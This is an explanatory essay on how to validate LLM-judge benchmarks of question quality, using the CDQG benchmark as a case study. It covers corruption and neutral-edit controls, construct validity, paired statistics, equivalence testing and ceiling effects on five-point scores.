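# Corrupted and False Statements as Controls for Benchmarks of Question Quality

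## How a question-quality benchmark works and why it needs a control

A question-quality benchmark scores a language model on the questions it asks. The model receives a short text, the *statement*, and writes a few questions about it, the *question set*. Another language model, the *judge*, then scores the question set against a written rubric. Researchers build these benchmarks because asking questions is a large part of learning, and a model that can notice what is missing from new information may be better at finding things out.

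A model may earn a high score by engaging with the statement, or just by writing fluent questions on roughly the right topic, which is much easier. Telling these apart requires a *control*, a comparison condition in which the score should change, or should stay the same, if the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

### Scoring questions without an answer key

Older research on question generation had something close to an answer key, a question that a person had written for each passage. A system received the passage and an answer contained in it, and had to write the matching question. *Ask to Learn* (Scialom and Staiano, 2019) gives a typical example, in which a system would take a sentence saying when AAAI, a scientific society for AI, began and produce "When was AAAI founded?" Researchers then counted how many words the system's question shared with the person's.

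Even there the key was poor. *QAScore* (2022) gives the example of two questions about a passage on Ireland, one asking for the country's capital and the other for the largest city in the province of Leinster. Both have the answer "Dublin", but they share hardly any words, so a word-overlap metric that uses one as the reference will give the other a low score. The metric can also score a bad question too high, because a system can copy most of the reference's wording and still leave out an essential part of the question, as *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation* (2024) points out.

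With curious questions the trouble gets worse, because the text no longer contains the answer. That is how Scialom and Staiano defined them: a curiosity-driven question asks for relevant information that the text lacks. They did find a way to score this automatically. They ran a question-answering model twice, once on the source sentence and once on the surrounding paragraph, and recorded its confidence in its answer each time. The reward they used for training was the difference:

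$$r = QA_{context} - QA_{source}$$

A question scores well only if the surrounding paragraph answers it and the source sentence does not. Reading-comprehension questions score badly because the sentence already answers them, and off-topic questions score badly because neither text does. This method requires a surrounding paragraph, which a stand-alone statement such as "Matter is composed of atoms" lacks.

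Work on scientific research questions has run into the same problem. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 computer science papers. They treat these only as reference points, since one set of background papers can support many good questions. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, has a system write questions from astronomy papers published up to the end of 2020, then checks whether papers from the following years took them up. This method requires years of later literature, and it also needs a baseline. In a larger run, later papers engaged with 96% of the questions from a directly prompted language model, but also with 73% of the questions from random templates.

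Most benchmarks therefore rely on an LLM judge. The judge receives the rubric, the statement and the question set in one prompt, and returns a score, usually with a short justification. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that a judge costs less than human raters, works at scale, and can assess qualities such as coherence and relevance that word-overlap metrics often miss. But the judge has no answer key either. Its score is an opinion about the question set, and it takes an experiment to find out whether that opinion depends on the right things.

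### The CDQG benchmark

CDQG (Curiosity-Driven Question Generation) is a benchmark of this kind. Javaji and Zhu described it in *What Would You Ask When You First Saw a²+b²=c²?*, which they first posted in September 2024 and published at the language-technology conference IJCNLP-AACL in December 2025.

The benchmark prompts each model to imagine that it is a human seeing the statement for the first time, and to list the five questions that would come to mind as most useful for learning about it. The model is therefore playing a role. GPT-4 doesn't need to ask what an atom is, so when it writes good questions, it is imitating a beginner well. That skill may or may not go with an ability to spot gaps in its own knowledge.

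The dataset holds 1,988 statements. Of these, 1,101 are scientific (483 in chemistry, 317 in mathematics and 301 in physics), at basic, intermediate and advanced levels. Another 300 are general statements about everyday life. The remaining 587 are deliberately wrong, such as "The sum of 5 and 6 is 55"; the 2024 version of the paper gives their number as 567. GPT-4 generated the statements under human oversight. Its instructions for physics were to write statements intriguing enough that a reader would automatically want to ask "why" or "how", so at least the physics statements lean towards material that is easy to ask about.

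The judges score each question set from 1 to 5 on three criteria. *Relevance* is how directly each question addresses the specific details and concepts in the statement. *Coherence* is how well the questions connect into a line of inquiry that would advance a beginner's understanding. *Diversity* is the range of aspects that the questions cover, and the rubric lists definitions, implications, applications, and theoretical underpinnings as examples. None of the three criteria refers to whether the statement is true.

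Three judges independently score every question set and justify their scores. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reads the three verdicts and issues the final scores. It is instructed to weigh the justifications instead of taking an average. Gemini did this merging in the 2024 version, and the heading of the merging prompt still names Gemini. The chain exists because of the volume, since eight models and 1,988 statements make 15,904 question sets and close to 48,000 verdicts before merging.

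Javaji and Zhu print one example in full. The statement is "Organic chemistry focuses on compounds containing carbon", and the questions come from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta.

| Scorer | Relevance | Coherence | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude (merged) | 4.5 | 4 | 4 |

The question set, as printed, has four questions, but the prompt asked for five. Only GPT-4's justification mentions an incomplete final question, and GPT-4 still gave the set scores of 5, 4 and 5. This example shows that an unfinished answer can get close to full marks, though one example can't show that the judges are lenient in general.

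The merging prompt presents the judges' scores as human scores, labelling them "Human 1", "Human 2" and "Human 3" and describing them as "three scorings by a human". A model that treats the numbers as human ratings may correct them less than it should. The judges are also among the eight models under test. The 2024 text names them as GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 8x7B and Gemini, while the printed example has GPT-4 in place of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but all four are being tested.

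### A small model near the top

The other four models were Phi-2 and the three sizes of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters, according to Microsoft's model card, making it the smallest of the models whose size is public. Yet Javaji and Zhu concluded that Phi-2 was "equally or more effective" than large models like GPT-4 and Mistral 8x7B, and that size alone does not determine what they call a model's knowledge acquisition potential.

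That wording somewhat overstates Phi-2's performance. Javaji and Zhu tabulate the best and worst model for each of 13 groups of statements on each criterion, which makes 39 cells. GPT-4 comes first in 17 cells and Phi-2 in 4. Surprisingly, Phi-2 never comes last. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 came first in 19 cells and Phi-2 in 5, and Phi-2 came last in two, both for wrong chemistry statements. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, about 26 times the size of Phi-2, came last in five. A table of best and worst models also leaves out the margins between them. These may have been small, since average relevance before any tampering was around 4.8 out of 5, which leaves very little room for a better model to score higher.

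Perhaps small models do ask good questions. Asking what an aluminosilicate is takes far less knowledge than explaining it, and a beginner ought to ask. Javaji and Zhu credit Phi-2's curated, "textbook-quality" training data, which Microsoft says includes synthetic texts and websites filtered for educational value. A model trained on such data could plausibly have learned to ask good questions about an unfamiliar subject.

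Or perhaps the scores reward something easier than engagement. The training data fit this explanation equally well, because textbook-like prose would also teach the form of an introductory question, regardless of the statement. Another statement in the paper's appendix is "Zeolites are microporous, aluminosilicate minerals used as commercial adsorbents and catalysts". Phi-2 generated questions about what zeolites are, how they work as adsorbents and catalysts, what their industrial applications are, what makes them unique, and whether using them raises environmental concerns. Four of the five would still work if "zeolites" were replaced with "lithium batteries". GPT-4 generated questions about the meaning of "microporous" and what aluminosilicate minerals are, which only someone reading this particular sentence would think of.

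The rubric gives little reason to deduct points from Phi-2's question set, though. The questions are all about zeolites, they move from definition to mechanism to use as a beginner's lesson would, and the aspects they cover are close to those the rubric lists as examples of diversity. The appendix gives no scores for these question sets, so the comparison illustrates the worry but doesn't confirm it.

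A few pages later, the appendix has a stranger case. Under a statement about the logarithm of a product, it lists five questions from Gemini about exponents, one of which asks why "the answer" is 8, though no 8 appears in the statement. Either Gemini generated questions unrelated to its input or someone filed them under the wrong heading. In both cases, the questions are fluent and vaguely mathematical but don't fit the statement. A benchmark of engagement should score them very low on relevance, but again there are no scores to check.

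*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) collects earlier findings that judges favour long answers, answers in certain positions, text from their own model family, and eloquent answers over more accurate ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reviews similar evidence that position, length and style influence judgements that should depend on the quality of the content. A bias towards fluent, well-ordered prose could explain Phi-2's result. Phi-2 was not a judge, so favouritism towards a judge's own family would, if anything, have worked against it. In the related task of writing research questions, Sinhahajari and colleagues found that judges rated model-written questions as highly novel and preferred them to the questions behind real papers, but domain experts preferred the real ones and found many of the generated questions narrow.

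Repeating the scoring would not show whether the scores reflect engagement, because a judge could give a generic question set a 5 every time and be consistently wrong. The doubt is about *construct validity*, the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is named after. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that the literature on judges has examined consistency at length but given construct validity limited attention.

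The CDQG results are out of date as a ranking of models. Newer models have long since replaced all eight that were tested, including Phi-2, which Microsoft Research announced in December 2023. The question about the scores still applies because it concerns the method.

Later evaluations of curiosity mostly do not grade the quality of question sets. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025), annotators record whether a model's reply to a statement contains any information-seeking question and whether it stays on topic. *Why Did Apple Fall* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a psychological questionnaire with behavioural tasks and reports curiosity-like patterns but no intrinsic trait. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) sorts the assistant's questions in four collections of conversations by function and classifies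 17–28% of them as curiosity-oriented.

### Noise in the questions, falsehood in the statements

CDQG contains two kinds of deliberate corruption that are easy to confuse. To validate the judges, Javaji and Zhu had GPT-4 spoil two or four of the questions in finished question sets, then scored the sets again. This is *noise injection*, which means degrading a text by a known amount to see whether its scores change accordingly. They left the statement unchanged.

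The false statements are a separate subset of the dataset. The model under test reads a statement that is already corrupted, and the aim is to see whether it asks anything that casts doubt on that statement. So the noise experiment tests the judges, and the false statements test the model that writes the questions. Neither one keeps a set of questions fixed and changes the statement that the judge reads with them.

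## What a change in score can and cannot prove

The judge gives a question set $Q$ about a statement $S$ the score $J(S, Q)$, with the rubric held constant. If the model $G$ writes the questions, then $Q = G(S)$, and the ordinary benchmark score is $J(S, G(S))$. The statement is an input to both the question-writer and the judge, and an experimenter can change it for either one.

### Three places to interfere

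| Intervention | Scores to compare | Link that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Damage the finished questions and keep the statement | $J(S, Q)$ and $J(S, Q')$ | The judge's response to the questions |
| Keep the questions and show the judge another statement | $J(S, Q)$ and $J(S', Q)$ | The judge's use of the statement |
| Change the statement before the model writes its questions | $J(S, G(S))$ and $J(S', G(S'))$ | The question-writer, with the judge mixed in |

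A judge's scores could change under CDQG's noise injection even if the judge ignored the statement, because a garbled question is bad whatever its topic.

The judge scores the same questions twice, once with the original statement and once with a replacement, so the questions' length and fluency can't explain a change in score. A judge that ignored the statement would return the same score both times, apart from random variation between runs.

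With CDQG's false statements, both of the texts that the judge reads may differ from the originals. The total change in score then has two parts:

$$J(S', G(S')) - J(S, G(S)) = \big[J(S', G(S)) - J(S, G(S))\big] + \big[J(S', G(S')) - J(S', G(S))\big]$$

The change in score after a statement is replaced has two parts. The first is the effect of pairing the old questions with the new statement, and the second is the effect of writing new questions for that statement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original pair scores 4.6, the old questions score 1.8 with the new statement, and the new questions score 4.6. The two parts are then −2.8 and +2.8, so the total change is zero, and both the judge and the question-writer are working as they should. But a judge that gives every question set a 4.6 would also produce a total of zero, so the total alone doesn't distinguish a good pair of models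 from a useless judge. To find out how a model handles a false statement, researchers have to look at the questions themselves.

### Controls with known answers

Medical researchers using patient records have the same difficulty, since a difference between two groups of patients can have many causes. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a chapter in a handbook on observational health data, recommends testing a method on questions whose answers researchers already know. A *negative control* is a case in which no effect should appear. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) recommended that epidemiologists use negative controls to detect confounding, meaning hidden differences between the groups. For example, a study of a flu vaccine might also count broken bones. The vaccine can't prevent fractures, so if vaccinated people have fewer of them, they were probably healthier or more careful to begin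 with.

For a question-quality benchmark, the natural negative control is a neutral edit, such as a change of layout. Which edits are neutral depends on the criterion. Shuffling the five questions should not change CDQG's relevance score, but it may disrupt the line of inquiry and so deserve a lower coherence score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) makes this point about judges in general. It adds that the size of an edit doesn't show whether it is neutral, since changing two words can alter the correct verdict and rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it unchanged.

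*Negative controls*, an epidemiology paper, warns that an unexpected effect in a negative control may come from a different bias than the one suspected, and that a result near zero may hide two biases that cancel out. The second problem could easily arise with judges. If a neutral edit raises the score by 0.5 for half of the statements and lowers it by 0.5 for the rest, the average change is zero, although the judge is reacting to something irrelevant every time. Reporting the average absolute change alongside the ordinary average helps to reveal this. *Negative controls and how to use them* also advises researchers to define the source of the bias and its expected direction in advance. For instance, someone who suspects that a judge rewards length would write down beforehand that padding the questions should raise the score.

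A *positive control* is a case where an effect should certainly appear, so it tests whether the experiment can detect one. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, included a simulated reviewer that always commented on the planted flaw, and confirmed that their analysis detected the effect. A simulated judge that takes a point off every damaged question set would serve the same purpose here. If the analysis misses that drop, then finding no change in the real judge's scores would not show that the judge overlooked the damage. A second positive control, replacing all five questions with random letters, would test the real judge as well as the analysis.

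Both kinds of control assume that each edit had its intended effect. A *manipulation check* is independent evidence that it did. In *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, Leiter, Lertvittayakumorjn and colleagues (2022) tested automatic techniques for finding weaknesses in metrics that score translations. These techniques alter a text in ways that are meant to preserve its meaning, so a change in score is treated as a mistake by the metric. But the alterations did not preserve the meaning, so without a manipulation check, a correct change in score could be counted as a mistake.

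Using a language model to check the edits can be circular, because the checking model may share the judge's blind spots. Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide whether an edit changed the correct verdict, and required agreement of at least 0.75. They also used three separate model families, one to write the edits, one to verify them and one to judge the results.

Researchers can also corrupt a text gradually. If one, two, three and then four of the five questions are bad, the relevance score should fall at each step. A judge that marks a set down for any oddity might instead deduct as much for one bad question as for four, and comparing only clean sets with heavily damaged ones would not reveal this. Even a steady decline doesn't identify its cause, because a set with four garbled questions is both less relevant and less fluent than a set with two.

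### Why a flat score is stronger evidence than a drop

Suppose four of the five questions about zeolites no longer have anything to do with the statement, human readers confirm this, and the relevance score stays at 4.6. It is hard to see how the score could be measuring relevance. The same result across enough statements is strong evidence against *content sensitivity*, the degree to which scores change when relevant content changes and nothing else does.

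A drop in score proves much less. It shows only that the judge responded to some difference between the two versions, and any corruption creates several differences at once. The table shows how four imaginary judges would respond to three ways of spoiling a question about zeolites. The first judge gives every question set a 4, the second scores only fluency, the third counts topic words that the questions share with the statement, and the fourth scores how well the questions fit this particular statement.

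| Judge | Scrambled word order | Fluent question about another topic | Fluent but generic question about zeolites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Fluency | Drop | Flat | Flat |
| Topic words | Flat | Drop | Flat |
| Fit with the statement | Drop | Drop | Drop |

If scores fall when a question's words are scrambled, the judge is not giving every question the same score or checking only for topic words. If scores fall when the question is changed to a different topic, the judge is not scoring fluency alone. But a judge that combined fluency with topic words would pass both tests and still be unable to recognise a generic question. This matters for CDQG because generic questions may have earned Phi-2 its high scores, and a large drop after such crude changes is almost no evidence against that possibility.

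Dycke and Gurevych likewise argue that an automatic reviewer of research papers will fail on real papers if it does not respond to planted flaws under controlled conditions, but that it may still do badly on real papers even if it does respond.

An older debate about datasets shows how easily people read too much into a passed test. In the SNLI dataset, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers found that models could often answer correctly from the hypothesis alone, which meant that the dataset contained unintended clues. They began to test datasets with models that see only part of the input, called *partial-input baselines*, and to treat a dataset as sound, or an example as genuinely hard, when the baseline failed.

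Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two artificial datasets to show that a dataset can pass partial-input tests and still be trivially easy for a model that sees the whole input. In one, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with that label. The hypothesis gives no clue to the answer, so a hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance, while a model that sees both parts can read the answer off the premise. A premise-only model could do the same, so in the other dataset they split the answer between the two sentences as code words. A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant "entailment", A with F meant "contradiction" and A with D meant "neutral". Neither sentence gives the answer away on its own, so this dataset passes both the hypothesis-only and premise-only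 tests.

They then found a clue of this kind in the real SNLI. Their classifier reached 88.28% accuracy with both sentences and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the second figure to 74.6%, so with one extra word the classifier solved 15% of the examples that had counted as hard. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". In two of the three most similar training examples, a child was smiling at a camera and the label was "contradiction", although a camera doesn't itself contradict crying.

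The corresponding test for a question-quality benchmark is to hide the statement from the judge. If the scores stay the same, the judge wasn't using the statement. If they change, the judge was using something in it, possibly just one noun such as "zeolites", as that classifier used "camera".

Neutral edits show whether a judge reacts to everything. Chen and colleagues measure *invariance*, the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter, and *sensitivity*, the probability that it changes after an edit that should matter. A judge that never changes its verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Both judges average 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report the two measurements separately and never report sensitivity without invariance.

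One study tested seven judges in four domains on whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. With cut-offs set so that invariance was at least 0.90, the judges' verdicts were very stable under irrelevant edits (average invariance 0.945) but changed after fewer than a third of the relevant ones (average sensitivity 0.319). The judges responded more often when a claim was widened from "this basin" to "all basins" than when "may improve" became "substantially and consistently improves". The gap was 0.121, in the same direction for all seven judges. Judging overclaiming is a different task from judging questions, so the figures may not carry over. But they show that stability under irrelevant edits can coexist with poor sensitivity, and that a judge which catches one kind of damage may miss another. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) also calls for separate evidence of stability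 and sensitivity. Its 102-row study met every criterion for cloned items but missed both strict criteria for usefulness.

### How much response makes a score valid?

Even if a judge responds to relevant damage, whether its score is a valid measure of question quality depends on what validity requires, and measurement theorists disagree about that.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Corruption experiments fit this definition well, since they vary the attribute on purpose and record what happens to the score. The paper opposes the more common approach of checking whether a test correlates with other things in the expected way. Correlations can mislead with language models. For example, *Quantifying construct validity in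 large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that statistical methods that look for a shared ability behind many benchmark scores often measure model size instead.

The requirement that the attribute exist is easy to overlook. Relevance and variety are fairly definite properties, and an experimenter can reduce either in a set of questions. It is less clear that a single further attribute exists, such as the "knowledge acquisition potential" that Javaji and Zhu discuss, and that the experiment varies it too. Evidence that the relevance score responds to relevance doesn't settle this.

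Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, objects that requiring an attribute to cause variation in a test's score is either too weak or too strong a standard for validity. If some variation in the attribute only has to cause some variation in the score, almost anything counts as a measure of almost anything. Intelligence may slightly affect income, and income affects how much people travel for leisure, so a survey of leisure travel would be a valid intelligence test. If all variation in the attribute must affect the score, and nothing else may, no real instrument qualifies. Even the best intelligence test has too few questions to detect every difference in intelligence, and motivation and mood also affect the results.

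Borsboom and colleagues can reply that the travel survey is valid but poor, since they separate validity from overall quality. Larroulet Philippi doubts that a label that covers such an instrument is useful, and argues that validity depends on the purpose. One example is the Hamilton scale, a depression questionnaire that includes items about sleep. It may be good enough to show that depression is more common in one region than another, but not to test a new antidepressant that makes people drowsy, because better sleep would improve the score even if the depression stayed the same.

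Judging validity relative to a purpose seems more useful for question-quality scores, because the evidence can then be matched to the use. Under the weak causal reading, a judge that responds to both relevance and fluency is a valid measure of each, which doesn't help explain why Phi-2 scored so well. A judge that gives much lower scores to garbled question sets is suitable for filtering them out. Ranking GPT-4 against Phi-2 requires evidence that the judge responds to the smaller differences between two fluent sets and does not respond to differences in style.

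Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) similarly advise in *Measuring what Matters* that a benchmark should measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". Damaging edits test whether it measures the phenomenon, and neutral edits test whether it measures anything else. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, even counting arguments that the tasks were realistic, which are much weaker evidence than experiments.

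### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A judge scores 100 question sets for relevance, and the average is 4.6. After a damaging edit the average is 2.1, and after a neutral edit of the original sets it is 4.5. The raw drop is 2.5, but 0.1 of it also appears when nothing important has changed. Subtracting that gives the adjusted effect:

$$(4.6 - 2.1) - (4.6 - 4.5) = 2.5 - 0.1 = 2.4$$

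The original score cancels out, so the adjusted effect is the neutral average minus the damaged average. The original score is still worth reporting because it shows how far the neutral edit alone moved the score. If the neutral average had been 3.0, the adjusted effect would have been 0.9, and most of the raw drop would have come from editing itself.

The subtraction works only if the neutral edit has the same side effects as the damaging one. If the damage halves the length of the questions and the neutral edit doesn't, part of the 2.4 may come from the change in length. Matching the side effects is harder than it sounds. Chen and colleagues describe a length control in RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score answers, that required the better answer in each pair to be no longer than the worse one. The control was meant to make length uninformative, but picking the shorter answer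 was correct for 59.7% of pairs.

#### Pairing the scores

Statements differ in how easy they are to ask about, and those differences can swamp the effect of an edit. The remedy is to compare each damaged question set with the original set for the same statement, from the same model, and then average the differences. With $n$ statements, the standard error of the average difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{n}}$$

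where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the original and damaged scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. An unpaired comparison leaves out the last term. Take an average drop of 0.2 over 100 statements, with both standard deviations at 0.8 and a correlation of 0.9 (again invented). Unpaired, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.42, so the drop might be nothing. Paired, it runs from 0.13 to 0.27. The data are the same in both cases.

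Pairing alone isn't enough when each statement gives several comparisons. In CDQG, eight models write questions for every statement. An awkward statement may affect all eight question sets, so 100 statements give fewer than 800 independent observations. Dycke and Gurevych, who had several edited versions of each paper, used a mixed-effects model that groups the results by paper. They also corrected for the number of reviewers they tested. Eight models and three criteria give 24 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one of them would look significant by chance. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

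#### Showing that nothing changed

Small experiments often miss real effects. Suppose scores drop by an average of 0.3 in a test on 20 statements, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.8. The drop isn't statistically significant, but it would be a mistake to call the score flat, because the data are also compatible with a drop of 0.8, which would be large on a five-point scale.

To show that a score stays about the same, researchers have to decide in advance what size of change would be too small to matter. If they choose 0.2, the whole confidence interval for the change has to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Statisticians call this an *equivalence test*. An interval from −0.03 to 0.05 would pass, and combined with a manipulation check it would be strong evidence that the judge doesn't respond to the damage. The same standard applies to neutral edits, where researchers are often hoping for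 "no significant change".

It is also a mistake to conclude that the two edits had different effects because the drop was significant after the damaging edit but not after the neutral one. One drop may just reach significance and the other just miss it. Showing a difference requires testing the adjusted effect itself, 2.4 in the example, with its own confidence interval.

#### Scores near the ends of the scale

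A five-point scale can't register differences beyond its ends. Two question sets that would deserve 5.8 and 5.1 on a longer scale both receive a 5. An edit that turned the better set into the worse one would not change the score, so an unchanged score is weaker evidence at the top of the scale than in the middle. This matters for CDQG, where relevance scores start close to the top. Severe damage would still lower them, but slight damage might not.

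The top of the scale can also create false drops. A question set that scored 5 can only stay at 5 or fall, so random variation between runs looks like damage from the edit. If researchers rescore only the sets that got a 5, without editing them, the average will probably fall. This rescoring is an easy way to measure the effect, and the neutral edit also captures it.

Scores near the bottom of the scale make it hard to measure the effect of adding more bad questions. If two bad questions lower a set's score to 1.2, two more can lower it by only another 0.2, and the judge will seem insensitive to the extra damage. The limit also makes criteria harder to compare, because a relevance score that starts at 4.8 can lose 3.8 points, while a diversity score that starts at 3.5 can lose only 2.5. Researchers can reduce these problems by choosing question sets that start near the middle of the scale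 and by reporting how many scores were at 1 or 5 before and after each edit.

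## Degrading the questions and keeping the statement

Javaji and Zhu wanted evidence that their judges could tell good questions from bad ones, without having people rate thousands of question sets. For their noise injection test, they had GPT-4 degrade finished question sets, then compared the judges' scores for the original sets, $J(S, Q)$, with those for the degraded sets, $J(S, Q')$. The scores fell sharply, but GPT-4 had made some of the questions so bad that the test was much easier than GPT-4's instructions called for.

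### How GPT-4 altered the question sets

GPT-4 rewrote every question set to damage its relevance, coherence or diversity, one quality at a time. It altered two questions in some versions and four in others, which made six new datasets.

The prompt gave GPT-4 the original query and the question set, and stated that the objective was to lower the three criteria. It then described a different kind of damage for each one:

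- To lower relevance, GPT-4 had to weaken the questions' connection to the main topic and "subtly shift focus without completely diverging into unrelated topics".
- To lower coherence, it had to change the order or content of the questions so that the line of inquiry became harder to follow.
- To lower diversity, it had to make the questions repeat themes or crowd around similar aspects.

GPT-4 returned the altered lists together with a count of the questions it had changed.

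In the 2024 version of the paper, average relevance fell from about 4.8 for the original sets to 2.2 with two altered questions and 1 with four. Coherence and diversity also fell at each step, but less. Javaji and Zhu explain that coherence depends on the flow of the whole set, which changing individual questions did not always disrupt. They argue that diversity is hard to reduce on purpose because narrowing a set of questions without losing the topic takes a good understanding of the subject.

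Both explanations concern the edits rather than the judges, so the smaller declines are hard to interpret. If an edit barely disrupted the sequence of questions, a small drop in coherence is correct, and a judge that took off two points would be making a mistake. If the edit did serious damage, the same small drop would be a sign of an insensitive judge. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of the damage that doesn't come from the judges.

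The relevance figures are odd in a different way. Suppose a set's score were just the average over its five questions, with 4.8 for each untouched question and 1 for each altered one. Two altered questions would bring the score to

$$\frac{3 \times 4.8 + 2 \times 1}{5} = 3.28$$

and four would bring it to 1.76. The reported averages are 2.2 and 1, so the judges deducted more than the share of bad questions would suggest. That may be reasonable, since the rubric asks for one score for the whole set, and two absurd questions could spoil a list of five. It also fits a judge that marks a set down heavily as soon as anything looks out of place. And since 1 is the lowest possible score, an average of about 1 means that almost every set received it, even though each was supposed to retain one good question.

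### A proof by contradiction?

Javaji and Zhu compare their reasoning to a mathematical proof by contradiction. The argument would be that if the judges couldn't distinguish good questions from damaged ones, their scores should not follow the amount of damage. The scores do follow it, so the judges can distinguish them.

This rules out a judge that gives every set the same score, or a random one. But Javaji and Zhu conclude more broadly that language models can effectively separate high-quality content from content compromised by noise. A proof by contradiction that a judge detects every kind of damage would have to assume that it misses some kind and derive an impossibility. The experiment shows only that the judge detects at least one kind, because it refutes only the assumption that the judge misses every kind.

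The argument also depends on the altered questions being worse, which Javaji and Zhu say they assumed. They verified that exactly two or four questions had changed in each set, but not whether the changes made those questions worse, merely different, or even better. The later version of the paper includes a bar chart of average human and machine scores for sets with zero, two and four altered questions, so people rated at least some of the altered sets. These averages can support the assumption in general, but they don't show which edits made a question worse, or by how much.

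### From black holes to the capital of France

The appendix prints one batch of altered question sets, all from the condition in which four questions are made less relevant. The statement is that black hole thermodynamics links the laws of thermodynamics to black holes, with entropy proportional to the event horizon's area and temperature related to surface gravity.

| Model that wrote the original set | One altered question | Another from the same set |
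|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8x7B | What are the different types of fruit? | What's the capital of France? |
| Phi-2 | What is a neutron star? | What is photosynthesis? |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | How do we measure the event horizon area in a desert? | How is gravity related in water buoyancy? |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | What is the color of black holes? | Are there any black holes in our solar system? |

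A question about the capital of France is clearly irrelevant here, even without a manipulation check. The experiment showed that the judges notice gross irrelevance, which any useful judge must do. But the prompt had asked for a subtle shift that stayed near the topic, and only the Llama set comes close to that. Its questions are about black holes but ignore the thermodynamics.

The sets of four altered questions therefore ranged from a slight drift to complete nonsense, and the average doesn't show whether the judges treated these differently. If the milder sets were common, an average near 1 would suggest that few of them scored well, which would be mildly encouraging. But if most of the altered sets looked like Mistral's, we can infer almost nothing about the rest from the average.

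GPT-3.5's altered set keeps some of the statement's vocabulary but loses its meaning. For example, the question about a desert uses the phrase "event horizon area" in a way that makes no sense. A judge that counted shared words would give it more credit than one that understood the statement. Readers could therefore learn more about the judges from the individual scores for sets like this than from the overall average.

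Phi-2's altered list has five questions, none of them about black holes, although GPT-4 should have left one question unchanged. The other seven lists have only four questions as printed, so either GPT-4 dropped the unchanged question or it was left out of the appendix. If the judges read lists with no original question, a relevance score of 1 is correct, which would explain the oddly steep decline.

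GPT-4 may also share the judges' blind spots, since its instructions named the same three criteria that the judges score, in similar terms. If both judge relevance crudely, such as by whether a question sounds like it belongs to the right school subject, GPT-4 will damage the feature that the judges check, and the scores will fall as expected. This objection doesn't apply to the absurd questions, because any reader would reject them. For milder edits, the only evidence that the questions got worse is agreement between two language models.

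Javaji and Zhu also did not score any neutral edits, such as sets in which GPT-4 had reworded two or four questions without changing their meaning. This hardly matters for relevance, since rewording is very unlikely to lower a score by 3.8 points on a five-point scale. It matters more for coherence and diversity, where part of a modest decline could come from rewriting alone, or from rescoring sets whose first scores were near the top of the scale.

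### Damage that stays on topic

Another batch in the appendix has a finer corruption, in which GPT-4 altered two questions in each set to lower diversity. The statement is that the diagonal of a cube is √3 times the length of a side. Two questions in Gemini's altered set are what a cube is and then what a cube is from a mathematical perspective. Two more are what "times the length of a side" means and then what it means in geometry. The last is whether the formula applies to cubes of different sizes.

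Each of these questions is fluent and about the statement, so a judge has to compare them to notice that the five questions cover only three things. This edit should lower diversity but barely change relevance, so it could also test whether the judges distinguish the two criteria. Javaji and Zhu, however, discuss each criterion's decline separately. A table with the three kinds of edit as rows and the three scores as columns would show whether a judge lowers only the score that each edit should affect or all three.

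But repetition is not the weakness that might have flattered Phi-2. The doubt there was about questions that are on topic, varied and shallow. Take a set that contains the question "Why is it √3 and not some other number?" Answering it leads a beginner to apply Pythagoras's theorem in three dimensions:

$$d^2 = s^2 + s^2 + s^2 = 3s^2$$

That question could be replaced with "What are cubes used for?", which is fluent, on topic and doesn't repeat anything. The replacement might even raise the diversity score, because the rubric lists applications among the aspects worth covering. A judge that interprets "specific details" well should lower the relevance score, but by how much is debatable. CDQG's noise experiment includes no planned comparison of this kind, so it doesn't show whether the judges can tell a shallow question from a probing one.

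Javaji and Zhu's own conclusions add to the doubt. They write that the models "often favored surface-level exploration", although the average relevance score was about 4.8. They suggest that later evaluations should also measure depth of reasoning, and that more varied and naturally occurring disturbances would be a better test than their injected noise.

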